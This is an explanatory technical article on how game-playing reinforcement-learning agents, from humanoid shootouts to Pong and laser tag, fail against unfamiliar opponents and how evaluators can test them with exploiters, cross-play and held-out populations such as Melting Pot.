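# Brittleness of learned game-playing agents when their opponents change

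## What it means for a learned player to be brittle

A learned player is brittle if it performs much worse when its opponent changes, even though the rules and the task stay the same. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a simulated penalty shootout between two humanoid robots. The striker had learned the game over hundreds of millions of simulated time steps, and the goalkeeper was then trained against that one striker. Instead of getting ready for the shot, the goalkeeper drops to the ground and wiggles its legs. The striker shuffles sideways, stamps its feet and falls over, so it fails to score and the goalkeeper wins.

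Both robots learned through reinforcement learning, a way of training a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The policy is usually a neural network. The humanoid here can drive 17 joints. It observes its own joints, the position of the ball, and its opponent's joint angles.

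Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, built the shootout and trained the striker. They gave 1,000 points to the player that succeeded and took 1,000 from the other. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Their training rewards were not strictly zero-sum, because the goalkeeper could earn an extra 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end. These bonuses made the defending look more realistic. The striker wins the game if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, whether or not it is standing, provided it stays within three units of the goal.

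The training opponents came from self-play, in which an agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, or against a partner learning alongside it. For each game, Bansal and colleagues randomly chose an earlier version of the partner. Self-play provides opponents of about the right strength without anyone programming them, but it makes the win rate, the most common measure of success, hard to interpret. In an even game, two players that improve together keep win rates near 50 percent, as do two that get worse together.

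### The opponent as part of the environment

The usual mathematical model of such a contest is the two-player Markov game. It consists of a set of states (for the shootout, the positions and velocities of both bodies and the ball), a set of actions for each player, a reward for each player, and a transition rule $T(s_{next} \mid s, a, b)$. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state when the players choose actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$. The agent controls only $a$. If the opponent follows a fixed policy $p'$, then from the agent's side the game behaves as though it had the transition rule

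$$T_{p'}(s_{next} \mid s, a) = \sum_b p'(b \mid s)\, T(s_{next} \mid s, a, b).$$

This rule changes when $p'$ changes, but $T$, which describes the physics and the rules of play, stays the same. For example, a shot to the left corner scores if the goalkeeper dives right but is saved if the goalkeeper dives left. This is why *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats opponents with fixed policies as effectively part of the environment. The best policy also changes, because it is a best response, meaning the policy that scores highest against a given opponent.

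Most of the literature discusses changes in the other players' behavior as an obstacle to learning, called non-stationarity, because they occur while the agent trains. These changes also matter after training has stopped. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected result can change even when the game and its own policy stay fixed. A tester creates this situation by swapping the opponent.

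A new opponent also changes what the agent sees. The striker's network trained on states that its past opponents helped produce, and these may have included few goalkeepers lying on their backs. In unfamiliar states the network still outputs an action, but training never used rewards to correct that action. In *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack*, Gleave told MIT Technology Review that researchers test an image classifier on pictures they kept out of its training, but typically train and test a reinforcement-learning agent in the same environment. If the opponent is part of the environment, then testing the agent against an opponent it trained with amounts to testing it on its training data.

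*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes agents that learned to play the video game Pong against a scripted paddle that always followed the ball. After about 6,000 training iterations, they often won with the full 21 points. Against a human, or a script that followed the ball only when it was approaching, they did no better than random actions. The likely reason is that a paddle that always follows the ball also reveals the ball's height, so a policy can use the paddle's position in place of the ball's as long as the opponent keeps tracking the ball.

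### Exploitability

How bad can it get? For zero-sum games there is an exact answer. Write $u(p, p')$ for the agent's expected result when it plays policy $p$ against an opponent with policy $p'$. The value of the game, $v^*$, is the result that a perfect player can guarantee itself against any opponent. The exploitability of $p$ is how far the agent's result against its worst-case opponent falls below that value:

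$$\text{exploitability}(p) = v^* - \min_{p'} u(p, p').$$

When both players have an exploitability of zero, neither can gain by changing its policy alone, so their policies form a Nash equilibrium. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages the two players' shortfalls, while *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) adds them, so the exploitability reported for the same pair of policies can differ by a factor of two.

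In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The rules are the same for both players, so $v^* = 0$. The table shows the expected score of three players against each fixed move.

| Player | vs. rock | vs. paper | vs. scissors | Worst result | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
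| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An opponent that mixes its moves gives the player a weighted average of the payoffs in the three columns, which can't be lower than the payoff in the worst column. For the player who always plays rock, the minimum is −1, against paper, and the exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1. The player who plays each move a third of the time wins, ties and loses equally often whatever the opponent does, so its minimum and its exploitability are both 0.

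The rock player and the evenly mixing player tie on average when they meet. Someone who tested the rock player only against the evenly mixing player would find nothing wrong with it, although anyone could learn to beat it after a few rounds. The evenly mixing player also misses the +1 that it would earn by playing paper. Zero exploitability protects a player from losing on average in an even game, but it does not make the player good at exploiting an opponent's mistakes.

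Exploitability also does not measure skill in the ordinary sense. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess agent that loses to one clever line of play with an agent that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, but the strong agent is obviously the better chess player. The same problem appears in their results for Leduc poker, a small research version of the game, where an agent trained for 100,000 episodes had a shortfall of 4.78 over the two seats, compared with 4.74 for a player choosing its moves at random.

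Nobody can compute the minimum exactly in large games such as Go, which has roughly $10^{170}$ decision points. But any single opponent gives a lower bound on exploitability. If the agent gets $u(p, p')$ against an opponent $p'$, its exploitability is at least $v^* - u(p, p')$, so one bad loss is enough to show that it is exploitable.

### Three ways to change the opponent

The mildest change is to a held-out opponent trained with the same algorithm and rewards, but in a separate run with a different random seed, the number that fixes the run's chance events. Such an opponent plays sensibly but has its own habits. Bansal and colleagues noticed that agents trained for very long became good against particular types of opponents and did not generalize to others, such as those from another seed. They point to a win rate that swings up and down during training as a sign of this problem. Matches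 between separate runs, known as cross-play, measure it more directly.

A tester can also use an odd opponent that nobody designed to beat the agent, such as one that moves at random, stands still or reacts slowly. These opponents are usually poor players, so a skilled agent should beat them easily. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered the Atari version of Pong so that the computer's paddle stands still while the ball travels toward the agent. An agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, went from 19 points ahead to 15 behind. One trained with PPO, which was also used to train the shootout players, went from 18 ahead to 15 behind.

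People coped much better, doing worse on only two of 15 altered games, and Pong was not one of them. Practice may explain some of their gain, because they always played the altered version last. The lazy paddle was not trained against any agent, but earlier research had already shown that Pong agents rely on the enemy paddle, so it is a less neutral test than an opponent that moves at random.

The harshest change is to an exploiter, such as the goalkeeper on the ground, which is trained to beat one frozen agent, meaning an agent whose policy no longer changes. The learning algorithm searches for any behavior that makes that agent lose, even if it is otherwise bad play.

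### Weakness, cycles and forgetting

A brittle agent does much worse against a new opponent than against familiar ones, so identifying one requires results against both. A weak agent does badly against nearly everyone. In the Pong experiment, an agent trained with another algorithm, IMPALA, was weaker than the DQN agent in the familiar game but much less brittle. It scored 9 against the normal paddle, compared with DQN's 19, and still scored 6 against the lazy one.

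The shootout results need the same care, because the goalkeeper wins whenever the striker fails for any reason. Gleave and colleagues found that goalkeepers moving at random or not at all won as many as 30 to 50 percent of games. Any goalkeeper would therefore probably have won some of the games the exploiter won, and we can tell how much of the striker's loss is due to brittleness only by comparing it with the striker's record against ordinary goalkeepers.

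Results are non-transitive when they form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This happens among simulated soccer teams as well as in rock-paper-scissors. A cycle does not establish brittleness, because brittleness depends on how far an agent's results drop. Three teams could form a cycle by each beating the next in 55 percent of games, without any of them collapsing. An agent could also collapse without a cycle, against an opponent that beats everyone else too. The two often occur together, since an exploiter that beats a strong agent may well lose to weaker ones.

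Forgetting is a change in the agent over the course of training. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that self-play is prone to forgetting, because agents overfit to the current opponent and lose the ability to beat past versions. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if one learner favors paper, the other shifts to scissors, the first then shifts to rock, and each new answer replaces an old one. A tester can detect forgetting by comparing the results of two checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) against the same opponent, and brittleness by comparing one checkpoint's results against two different opponents.

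One small experiment showed both forgetting and brittleness. Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, trained two agents together in a game where players paint and lock the tiles of a ten-by-ten grid. After 8,000 training games, the agent beat a player that moved at random in 73.5 percent of games. After 12,000, it beat the random player in only 21.6 percent, and this drop is forgetting. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50 percent throughout the decline, and the gap between that rate and 21.6 percent is brittleness. This was a single run of one simple game, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often.

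The two narrow policies cannot have been in a Nash equilibrium in the full sense of the term, although Singh describes the outcome as one. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium policy would win at least about half its games against any opponent, including one that moves at random, allowing for rare ties. By the lower bound above, the agent's exploitability was at least about 0.28 if a win counts as 1. At most, the two learners had reached a standoff that their own small updates did not break.

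### Why an agent can pass one test and fail another

Holding its own against a competent opponent doesn't guarantee that an agent will beat a feeble one. Singh's agent held its own against a trained partner but lost to random moves. An agent can also beat feeble opponents and still lose to an exploiter. In a second humanoid game, where a runner must get past a blocker, Gleave and colleagues found that random and motionless blockers won less than 1 percent of games, but an exploiter that never stood up won most of them. The runner could handle strange opponents in general but had a weakness that only a targeted search exposed.

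A learned player can do well on one test of brittleness and badly on another for two reasons. First, each opponent leads the agent into a different set of states, and behavior that works in one set may not work in another. Second, the tests summarize results differently. Matches against held-out opponents give an average that depends on which opponents are included, while exploitability depends only on the worst opponent for the agent. Against ninety players who always choose scissors and ten who always choose paper, a player who always chooses rock averages +0.8, close to the maximum of +1. Its exploitability is still 1, because a player who always chooses paper beats it every time.

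An agent that gets at least $v^*$ against the best response to it gets at least $v^*$ against every opponent, so only the exact minimum would make other tests unnecessary. Training an exploiter is an attempt to find that best response. If the exploiter wins, the weakness is real, but it may fail because it was trained badly.

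## Finding out which opponents the agent trained against

An evaluator should read the agent's training record before playing any test matches. The record consists of the code that picked the opponents, the rewards those opponents trained on, the saved checkpoints and the random seeds. The evaluator can use these to work out which opponents the agent met, how often, and at what stage of its training. An opponent missing from the record is a good candidate for a test match, though the agent may cope with play it has never seen.

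### Playing the latest copy

In the simplest form of self-play, each learner always faces the current version of its opponent. Bansal and colleagues tried this with simulated four-legged bodies called ants, in a game where each player races to a goal on the opposite side. One ant got ahead early in training and the other never caught up, probably because a learner that loses nearly every game gets nearly the same reward whatever it does, which gives the algorithm little information about which actions work better.

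Even if the agent and its partner remain equally strong, the agent only practices against its partner's current strategy, so it may forget how to beat other opponents, as Singh's agent did. An evaluator who finds this scheme in the record should first test the agent against the partner's earlier checkpoints, which need no further training.

### Sampling earlier versions

The shootout players faced randomly chosen old versions of their partners for this reason. Bansal and colleagues tested how old the opponents should be in sumo, where each player tries to knock the other down or push it out of a round ring. If the newest version came from training iteration $v$, they chose the opponent uniformly at random from the versions between $\delta v$ and $v$. Setting $\delta = 1$ gives only the latest version, and $\delta = 0$ gives the entire history. They trained agents with four settings of $\delta$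 and played them against each other. The table shows each agent's average results against the other three, in percent, with draws making up the rest.

| Opponents in training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25 | 53 | 34 | 41 |
| Most recent fifth | 40 | 40 | 36 | 42 |
| Most recent half | 63 | 17 | 36 | 41 |
| Entire history | 35 | 54 | 50 | 32 |

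Humanoids did best when they trained against the most recent half of their opponent's past versions, while ants did best with the entire history. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained humanoid can't stand and loses within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing from it, while an untrained ant in a small ring is still a decent opponent. Training against only the latest version gave the fewest wins for both bodies, although for ants the middle settings were only two points better.

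Each win rate is an average over 30 checkpoints, with 800 games for each. Averaging removes most of the luck in the matches but not the luck in training, because checkpoints from one run share its history. The experiment as described had one agent for each setting, so a different seed might have changed the ranking.

The sampling rule also determines how much practice the agent gets against each version. When the opponents come from the entire history, a version saved at iteration $s$ gets a share of about $1/v$ of the games at each later iteration $v$. By the final iteration $V$, the agent has played it for the equivalent of

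$$\sum_{v=s}^{V} \frac{1}{v} \approx \ln\frac{V}{s}$$

full iterations. In a run of 1,000 iterations, this comes to about 4.6 iterations of practice against the version from iteration 10, but only 0.1 against the version from iteration 900. If the opponents come from the most recent half instead, every version from the first 500 iterations gets the same amount, $2 \ln 2$ or about 1.4 iterations. So "trained against past versions" can describe very different amounts of practice, and under both rules the agent has had the least practice against the newest versions.

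Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used much older copies of the agent as opponents. They trained a 51-centimeter humanoid robot to play one-against-one soccer in simulation and then ran the policy on real robots. The robot first learned to score against an untrained opponent, which fell over almost immediately and stayed down. This taught it to shoot but gave it little awareness of opponents. The researchers then combined this skill with a separately trained skill for getting up, and continued with self-play. In this stage, they drew opponents from the oldest quarter of the agent's saved checkpoints, plus an untrained agent, so that the opponents improved slowly.

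Haarnoja and colleagues compared this scheme with others in simulation, using five seeds per method and 100 matches against each of six fixed opponents. Drawing opponents from all the checkpoints made training less stable and the final agents worse. Agents that trained directly against the six test opponents did slightly worse than the self-play agents, which had not trained against them. However, one of the six was a final agent from the full training method, so it may have resembled opponents the self-play agents had faced in training.

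Old checkpoints worked here, although humanoid wrestlers did better with recent ones. One possible reason is that the soccer agent learned from policies that could already get up and shoot, so even its early checkpoints may soon have become useful opponents. The two projects also used different learning algorithms and rewards. An evaluator shouldn't assume that a rule for choosing opponents will carry over from one game to another.

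The measured tests on the physical robots used a much easier opponent, a robot that did not move. When it stood midway between the agent and the ball, the agent walked around it in all ten trials and scored in nine. When it stood off to the side, the agent scored in 13 of 14. These results show that the agent takes the opponent's position into account, but not that it can handle an opponent that reacts. Haarnoja and colleagues also ran full matches on the physical robots and present them through selected extracts and descriptions of the agent's behavior.

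### Populations of learners

When an agent trains only against its own past versions, all its opponents come from one line of descent. If none of those versions uses a certain defense, the agent never faces it in training. Training several policies together gives each of them more varied opponents.

Bansal and colleagues trained three sumo policies as a pool, each facing opponents drawn at random from it. They also trained three policies separately by self-play, then matched the best policy from the pool against the best of the separate ones. The pooled policy did significantly better for humanoids, but there was little difference for ants. They attribute the lack of difference to ants from different runs behaving too much alike for a pool to add anything.

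In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained a larger population of 32 agents to play two-against-two soccer. The program drew four agents at random for each match, so each agent's teammates varied as well as its opponents. If only one of the 32 agents used a particular style, any other agent would play against that style in about 6 percent of its matches.

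The project used population-based training, which also replaces weak agents during the run. If an agent's expected win rate against another fell below 47 percent, it could inherit the stronger agent's network, with random changes to settings such as the weights on its rewards. Liu and colleagues limited how often this happened to keep the population varied. Still, each copy replaces one agent's network with another's, so 32 agents at the end of a run may descend from far fewer of the original networks. If the record includes a log of the copying, an evaluator can count how many original networks still have descendants.

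Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, moved simulated football to humanoid bodies with 56 controllable joint movements. They ran three experiments with 16 players each, and trained the players for 80 billion time steps, or about six weeks. For each match they drew two players at random and formed each team from two copies of one player. A player therefore always trained with a copy of itself as its teammate, so pairing it with a different teammate in an evaluation tests it in a situation it never trained for.

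The opponents' movements were also limited. Every player controlled its body through a fixed motor module, a network that turns a short-term movement plan into joint movements. The module had learned from about an hour and 45 minutes of motion capture of people playing football. This helped the players run and turn realistically, but it also made them less likely to meet an opponent that moved in a way people don't. The players also learned from four drills, such as dribbling and shooting, before they played matches.

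An agent can also train against an opponent without learning to respond to it. After about five hours of training, moving the ball to a random position changed a player's action probabilities about 700 times as much as moving an opponent did, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The players responded more to one another later in training. An evaluator should therefore give little weight to opponents that appeared only in the early hours.

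### Leagues with exploiters

The players in these soccer populations all trained to become good at soccer, whereas a league also contains learners trained only to find weaknesses in other agents. The best-known example is AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II that DeepMind published in 2019. Its main agents trained against the whole league, including past versions of themselves. Main exploiters trained against the main agents to find their current weaknesses, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared across the league. Frozen copies of all three types joined the league, so the main agents kept facing tricks that had worked on them before.

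An exploiter can expose the agent to behavior that ordinary self-play tends to eliminate because it would work badly against anyone else. But the league covers only the weaknesses its exploiters found. An evaluator should ask how many exploiters there were, how long each trained, and how often they won, since a low win rate may only mean that they trained badly.

### Policy-space response oracles

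Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, use game theory to choose the training opponents. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method, which treats a whole policy the way rock-paper-scissors treats a single move. It starts with one policy for each player, usually one that acts at random, and then repeats this loop:

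1. Play the saved policies against each other and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Use the table to compute a mixture for each player, meaning a probability for each of its saved policies.
3. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture. This policy is an approximate best response to the mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the set and return to the first step.

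For example, suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with only rock, and the mixture is always a Nash equilibrium of the table. The best response to rock is paper. Once the table contains rock and paper, both players should always play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three moves in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No move scores above 0 against this mixture, so the loop stops.

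The last policy added was "always scissors", which has an exploitability of 1, while the mixture's is 0. So an evaluator should check whether the developers are submitting the mixture or only the newest network.

Several older methods are special cases of PSRO that differ in how they choose the mixture, as Lanctot and colleagues show.

| Method | What the new policy trains against |
|---|---|
| Independent learning | The policy that the opponent is learning at the same time |
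| Iterated best response | The opponent's last finished policy |
| Fictitious play | All the opponent's finished policies, with equal probability |
| Double oracle | An equilibrium mixture of the opponent's finished policies |

The extreme settings in the sumo experiment roughly correspond to independent learning and fictitious play, although the sumo agents kept training one network instead of adding a new best response each time.

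Double oracle is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game if several conditions hold. Each player must have a finite number of deterministic policies, and the payoff table and its equilibrium must be exact. Each new policy must be an exact best response among all possible policies, and the loop must run until neither player can gain by switching policies.

To see why, suppose the best response gains nothing against the mixture. Then no other policy gains anything either. If this holds for both players, the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. If a best response does gain, it can't already be in the table, because no policy in the table can gain against the table's equilibrium. The loop therefore adds a new policy each time, and it must end if the number of policies is finite. In the worst case it has to add every policy, as it does in rock-paper-scissors,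 and this can take a very long time in a large game.

Deep learning does not meet these conditions. A humanoid with continuous joint commands has infinitely many possible policies, and the table contains averages from a limited number of matches. Most importantly, reinforcement learning finds a policy that does well against the mixture but does not guarantee that it is the best one. If it misses a winning reply, the loop may stop even though one exists. If we knew that no reply could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, the mixtures would be within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium, but nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for neural networks in a large game.

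Even training against an exact equilibrium would leave out some opponents. Lanctot and colleagues warn that policies trained only against equilibrium mixtures can't generalize to parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches, and a weak or unusual opponent may lead the agent there. They therefore gave every saved policy a minimum probability of being chosen as a training opponent.

In Leduc poker, agents with PSRO-style training did better against fixed opponents than agents trained by a neural-network version of fictitious play, but the fictitious-play agents eventually became less exploitable. PSRO-style training also reduced the loss in cross-play, which the next section covers.

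### Making PSRO cheaper

PSRO takes a lot of computation because every new policy needs its own reinforcement-learning run, which may have to relearn basic skills. Researchers have tried to make it more efficient by training policies in parallel, replacing some matches with a learned model of the game, or storing many policies in one network. Policies stored in one network may share weaknesses, so an evaluator shouldn't count them as fully separate opponents.

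Standard PSRO plays a separate set of training games for each player's best response. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, instead train both players' new policies on one set of games between the current mixtures. In Leduc poker, with 100 rounds and 10,000 games per best response, this cuts the number of training games from 2 million to 1 million.

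The shared games contain little information about actions that the mixtures rarely choose, and a good reply may depend on those actions. The basic method worked in Kuhn poker, a smaller game, but in Leduc poker it stopped improving at a higher exploitability than standard PSRO. To fix this, Bighashdel and colleagues had each player follow its unfinished new policy part of the time while the program collected data. The revised method came close to the accuracy of standard PSRO using half as many games. Going back to separate training every tenth round removed most of the remaining difference.

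They also proved a guarantee for finite two-player zero-sum games. Let $q$ be the probability of this exploration and $R$ the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. If each new policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response to the exploring opponent, the final mixtures are within $\varepsilon + 2Rq$ of an equilibrium. But the best results came with $q = 0.5$, where the bound is $\varepsilon + R$. No player can gain more than $R$ by switching policies, so at this setting the bound would hold for any policies. The evidence for the method is its measured exploitability in Leduc poker, averaged over three seeds.

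### Choosing opponents and situations together

An agent can also overfit to the situations in which it meets its opponents. When Bansal and colleagues trained penalty kickers without varying the starting positions, the kickers overfit to the ball position used in training. A training record should therefore show which opponents the agent met in which situations.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a training method that chooses opponents and environments together. MAESTRO keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a store of environments in which the learning agent had high regret against that opponent. Regret is the gap between the agent's result and the result the best policy would get in the same situation. MAESTRO then trains the agent on the opponent-environment pairs with the highest regret.

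Choosing the opponent and the environment separately can miss the worst pair. Suppose an agent's regret against opponent A is 5 in both an open field and a maze, while its regret against opponent B is 9 in the open field and 0 in the maze. A and the open field have the higher average regrets, but pairing them gives a regret of only 5, compared with 9 for B in the open field.

Samvelyan et al. tested MAESTRO in laser tag, with ten seeds, and in car racing, with five. As training went on, MAESTRO chose laser tag levels with more walls and race tracks with sharper turns. It has to estimate regret, the gap between the best policy's score and the agent's, because nobody knows the best possible score in such games. If the estimate is too low, MAESTRO can miss a combination of level and opponent that the agent handles badly. It also can't choose an opponent that isn't in its population.

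### Questions to ask about the record

An evaluator should first ask how many independent runs there were. Runs are independent if they started from different seeds and shared no trained parts, so checkpoints from one run don't count separately, and neither do members of one population. The 48 humanoid soccer players of 2021 came from three runs, which shared a motor module. If a training method produces a weakness in one run out of five, the chance that none of three independent runs shows it is about 51 percent. With ten runs, the chance falls to about 11 percent.

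How the developers chose the agent from these runs also matters. Liu and colleagues chose the top three players in each humanoid population by their ratings against 13 held-out opponents, then reported those same ratings. Choosing and scoring players on the same matches tends to make them look a little better than they are. Scoring the chosen players on new matches would avoid this.

The differences between opponents matter because a hundred checkpoints that all play rock give an agent no practice against paper. An evaluator with access to the saved opponents can build a payoff table like the one in PSRO. If two opponents get almost the same results against everyone, one of them may add little. They could also be getting those results in different ways, which watching some of their matches may show.

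Finally, the opponents' rewards can help identify behaviors that never appeared in training. In the game where a runner must get past a blocker, Bansal and colleagues gave a successful blocker 1,000 points if it was standing at the end and 0 if it was not, so blockers had a strong reason to stay on their feet. The runner probably met some fallen blockers, because untrained humanoids can't stand, but these had not learned to win from the ground. The exploiter that later beat the runner never stood up.

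An evaluator should find out whether a behavior appeared in training, whether the opponents using it were any good, and whether the agent still met them late in training. One way is to replay saved opponents from each stage of training and measure how much time they spend lying down, standing still or away from their usual positions. The evaluator should first test the agent against behaviors that are rare or missing among the later opponents.

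## Testing against opponents from outside the training run

Once an evaluator knows which opponents the agent trained against, the next step is to test it against new ones. The easiest way to get them is to rerun the developers' training code with a different random seed.

### Cross-play and joint policy correlation

In a two-player game, a cross-play test has four steps:

1. Train several runs that differ only in their seed. Each run produces a policy for player 1 and a policy for player 2.
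2. Freeze all the policies.
3. Play each player-1 policy against each player-2 policy for the same number of games. Enter the average results in a matrix, with a row for each player-1 policy and a column for each player-2 policy, both in the order of the runs.
4. Compare the diagonal, where the two policies trained together, with the other entries, where they are strangers.

Lanctot and colleagues, who introduced PSRO, also proposed a measure for the last step, which they call joint policy correlation. If $D$ is the mean of the diagonal and $O$ is the mean of all the other entries, the average proportional loss is

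$$\frac{D - O}{D}.$$

They measured it in games on small grids, using training runs that differed only in their random seed. Each player saw only the squares around it, mostly those in front. In laser tag, a player earns a point for hitting the other twice with a beam of light. The other player then returns to a starting position but loses no points. Each entry in the matrix is the two players' combined points in a 1,000-step game, averaged over 100 games. On the smallest map, $D$ was 30.44 and $O$ was 20.03, so the loss was (30.44 − 20.03) / 30.44, or 34.2 percent.

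| Game | Trained together ($D$) | Strangers ($O$) | Loss | Loss with DCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, medium map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, large map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Finding a path | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | Below 0 |

The losses are as published, but the row for the medium map is inconsistent. The means in that row give a loss of 60.7 percent, and the published DCH means for the same map give 13.1 percent.

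In games of gathering apples and finding a path, agents did about as well with players from other training runs as with their own training partners. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these games don't require coordination, so each policy works independently of the other. A small drop in score may therefore mean only that the other player hardly matters in that game, not that the agent copes well with unfamiliar players.

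The last column shows the paper's method, deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH), a version of PSRO that trains its policies in parallel. On the small map, it cut the loss to 5.5 percent. Strangers scored 26.63 together, up from 20.03, while training partners scored 28.20, slightly less than before. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Its agents played more consistently with strangers than agents trained with two older methods did, but scored a little lower with their own partners.

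The 5.5 percent loss is for DCH's full mixture of policies. When Lanctot and colleagues tested only the network from the highest level of training, the loss on the small map was 14.7 percent. On the large map, however, that network alone did better than the mixture, with a loss of 11.8 percent.

### Why zero-sum games need more care

In a game like Hanabi, where all players share one score, a lower score in cross-play means that agents from different training runs play worse together. A lower total is harder to interpret in laser tag, because it could also mean that these agents are better at dodging each other.

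In a zero-sum game, the two players' points add up to zero in every entry, so $D$ and $O$ are both zero and the loss is undefined. Lanctot and colleagues also give a general version that keeps a separate matrix for each player. But whatever player 1 loses away from the diagonal, player 2 gains:

$$O_1 - D_1 = -(O_2 - D_2).$$

In a zero-sum game, average scores can't show that both players do worse against unfamiliar opponents, even if both are brittle, because one player's loss is the other's gain. If the game is also symmetric and every policy plays in both seats, the cross-play average is always an even result, so the evaluator has to look at individual pairings.

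A low score in one pairing may only mean that the opponent is stronger. Suppose that in the penalty shootout, the striker from run 1 wins 60 percent of games against its own goalkeeper but only 35 percent against the goalkeeper from run 2. The striker from run 3 is a useful comparison because it has never met the run 2 goalkeeper either. If it also wins about 35 percent against that goalkeeper, the goalkeeper may be better, though the two strikers could share a weakness. If it wins 60 percent, and the two strikers do about equally well against other goalkeepers, the run 1 striker has a particular problem with the run 2 goalkeeper. The striker from run 2 isn't a fair comparison because it trained against that goalkeeper, so the test needs at least three runs, and preferably more.

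### What a cross-play average can hide

A cross-play average can be far from the score of every pair it includes. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) found that some runs in a cooperative hint-guessing game fell into clusters. Policies from the same cluster played together almost as well as training partners, while policies from different clusters scored close to zero. If ten runs formed two clusters of five, each policy would play well with four of the other nine and score close to zero with the remaining five. The cross-play average would be about 44 percent of the training score, although every pair would score either close to the training score or close to zero.

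The average also depends on whether it includes the worst run. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), which describes cross-play as a low-effort proxy for play with humans, reports one score for all its runs and another without the worst. An evaluator should report the score that includes the worst run, because another run of the same code could turn out just as badly.

Each run also appears in many entries, so the 56 off-diagonal entries from eight runs are not independent measurements. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) therefore used each seed in only one pairing per version of the code when they estimated the uncertainty. In one version, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker policies. If every seed played every other, 18 of the 28 pairs would include at least one of these three.

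### How Melting Pot builds its opponents

Rerunning the same training code yields only the kinds of opponents that code tends to produce. An evaluator can instead build a fixed pool of held-out opponents and use it to test agents from many developers. The best-known example is Melting Pot, a set of tests that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. It began with 21 games for two to 16 players and more than 80 test scenarios. Some games are competitive, some are cooperative, and many mix the two.

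Melting Pot lets developers train their agents in each game for as long as they like, but never with the players used in the test, called the background population. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the agents should already know the environment, so that the test measures only their ability to deal with unfamiliar players.

To build the background players, Leibo and colleagues decided how each one should behave, then wrote a reward for that behavior. The reward could depend on game events that the tested agents never observe, which made the behavior easier to learn. For more complicated behavior, they trained several simple skills and joined them with short scripts. For example, one player in a river-cleaning game cleans only while others are cleaning.

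They then trained the players, often alongside others likely to resemble the agents under test. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where players collect their moves from a map, they trained specialists in each move together with players that pursued the ordinary reward. They tested each candidate in 10 to 30 games with other players and rejected it if it didn't behave as intended.

Some scenarios place a few tested agents among many background players, while others do the reverse. Still others use copies of one tested agent for every player, which can reveal that each member of a group learned only one part of the job and depends on the others for the rest.

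The test scenarios revealed failures that the training scores did not show. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on their own rewards and others on the group's average reward. With two of the learning algorithms, both kinds got similar training scores in two games where players gain by coordinating. In the test scenarios, the agents trained on the group reward scored much closer to random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so selfish players could exploit them.

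Melting Pot scores run from 0 for the worst agent tried in a scenario to 1 for the best. The best is often an exploiter trained directly on that scenario, but exploiters failed in some scenarios because the background players were too strong to learn against from scratch. An agent can therefore score 1 without having found the best possible play. Melting Pot also left out physics-based games, so it does not directly test humanoid soccer players.

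### What happened in the Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition based on four of the games. Teams could study 22 public scenarios while the organizers kept 51 others hidden. During a ten-day practice phase, the teams received scores on 12 of the hidden scenarios and could change their agents in response. Each team then chose up to three submissions, and the organizers ranked the teams by their best score across all 51 hidden scenarios.

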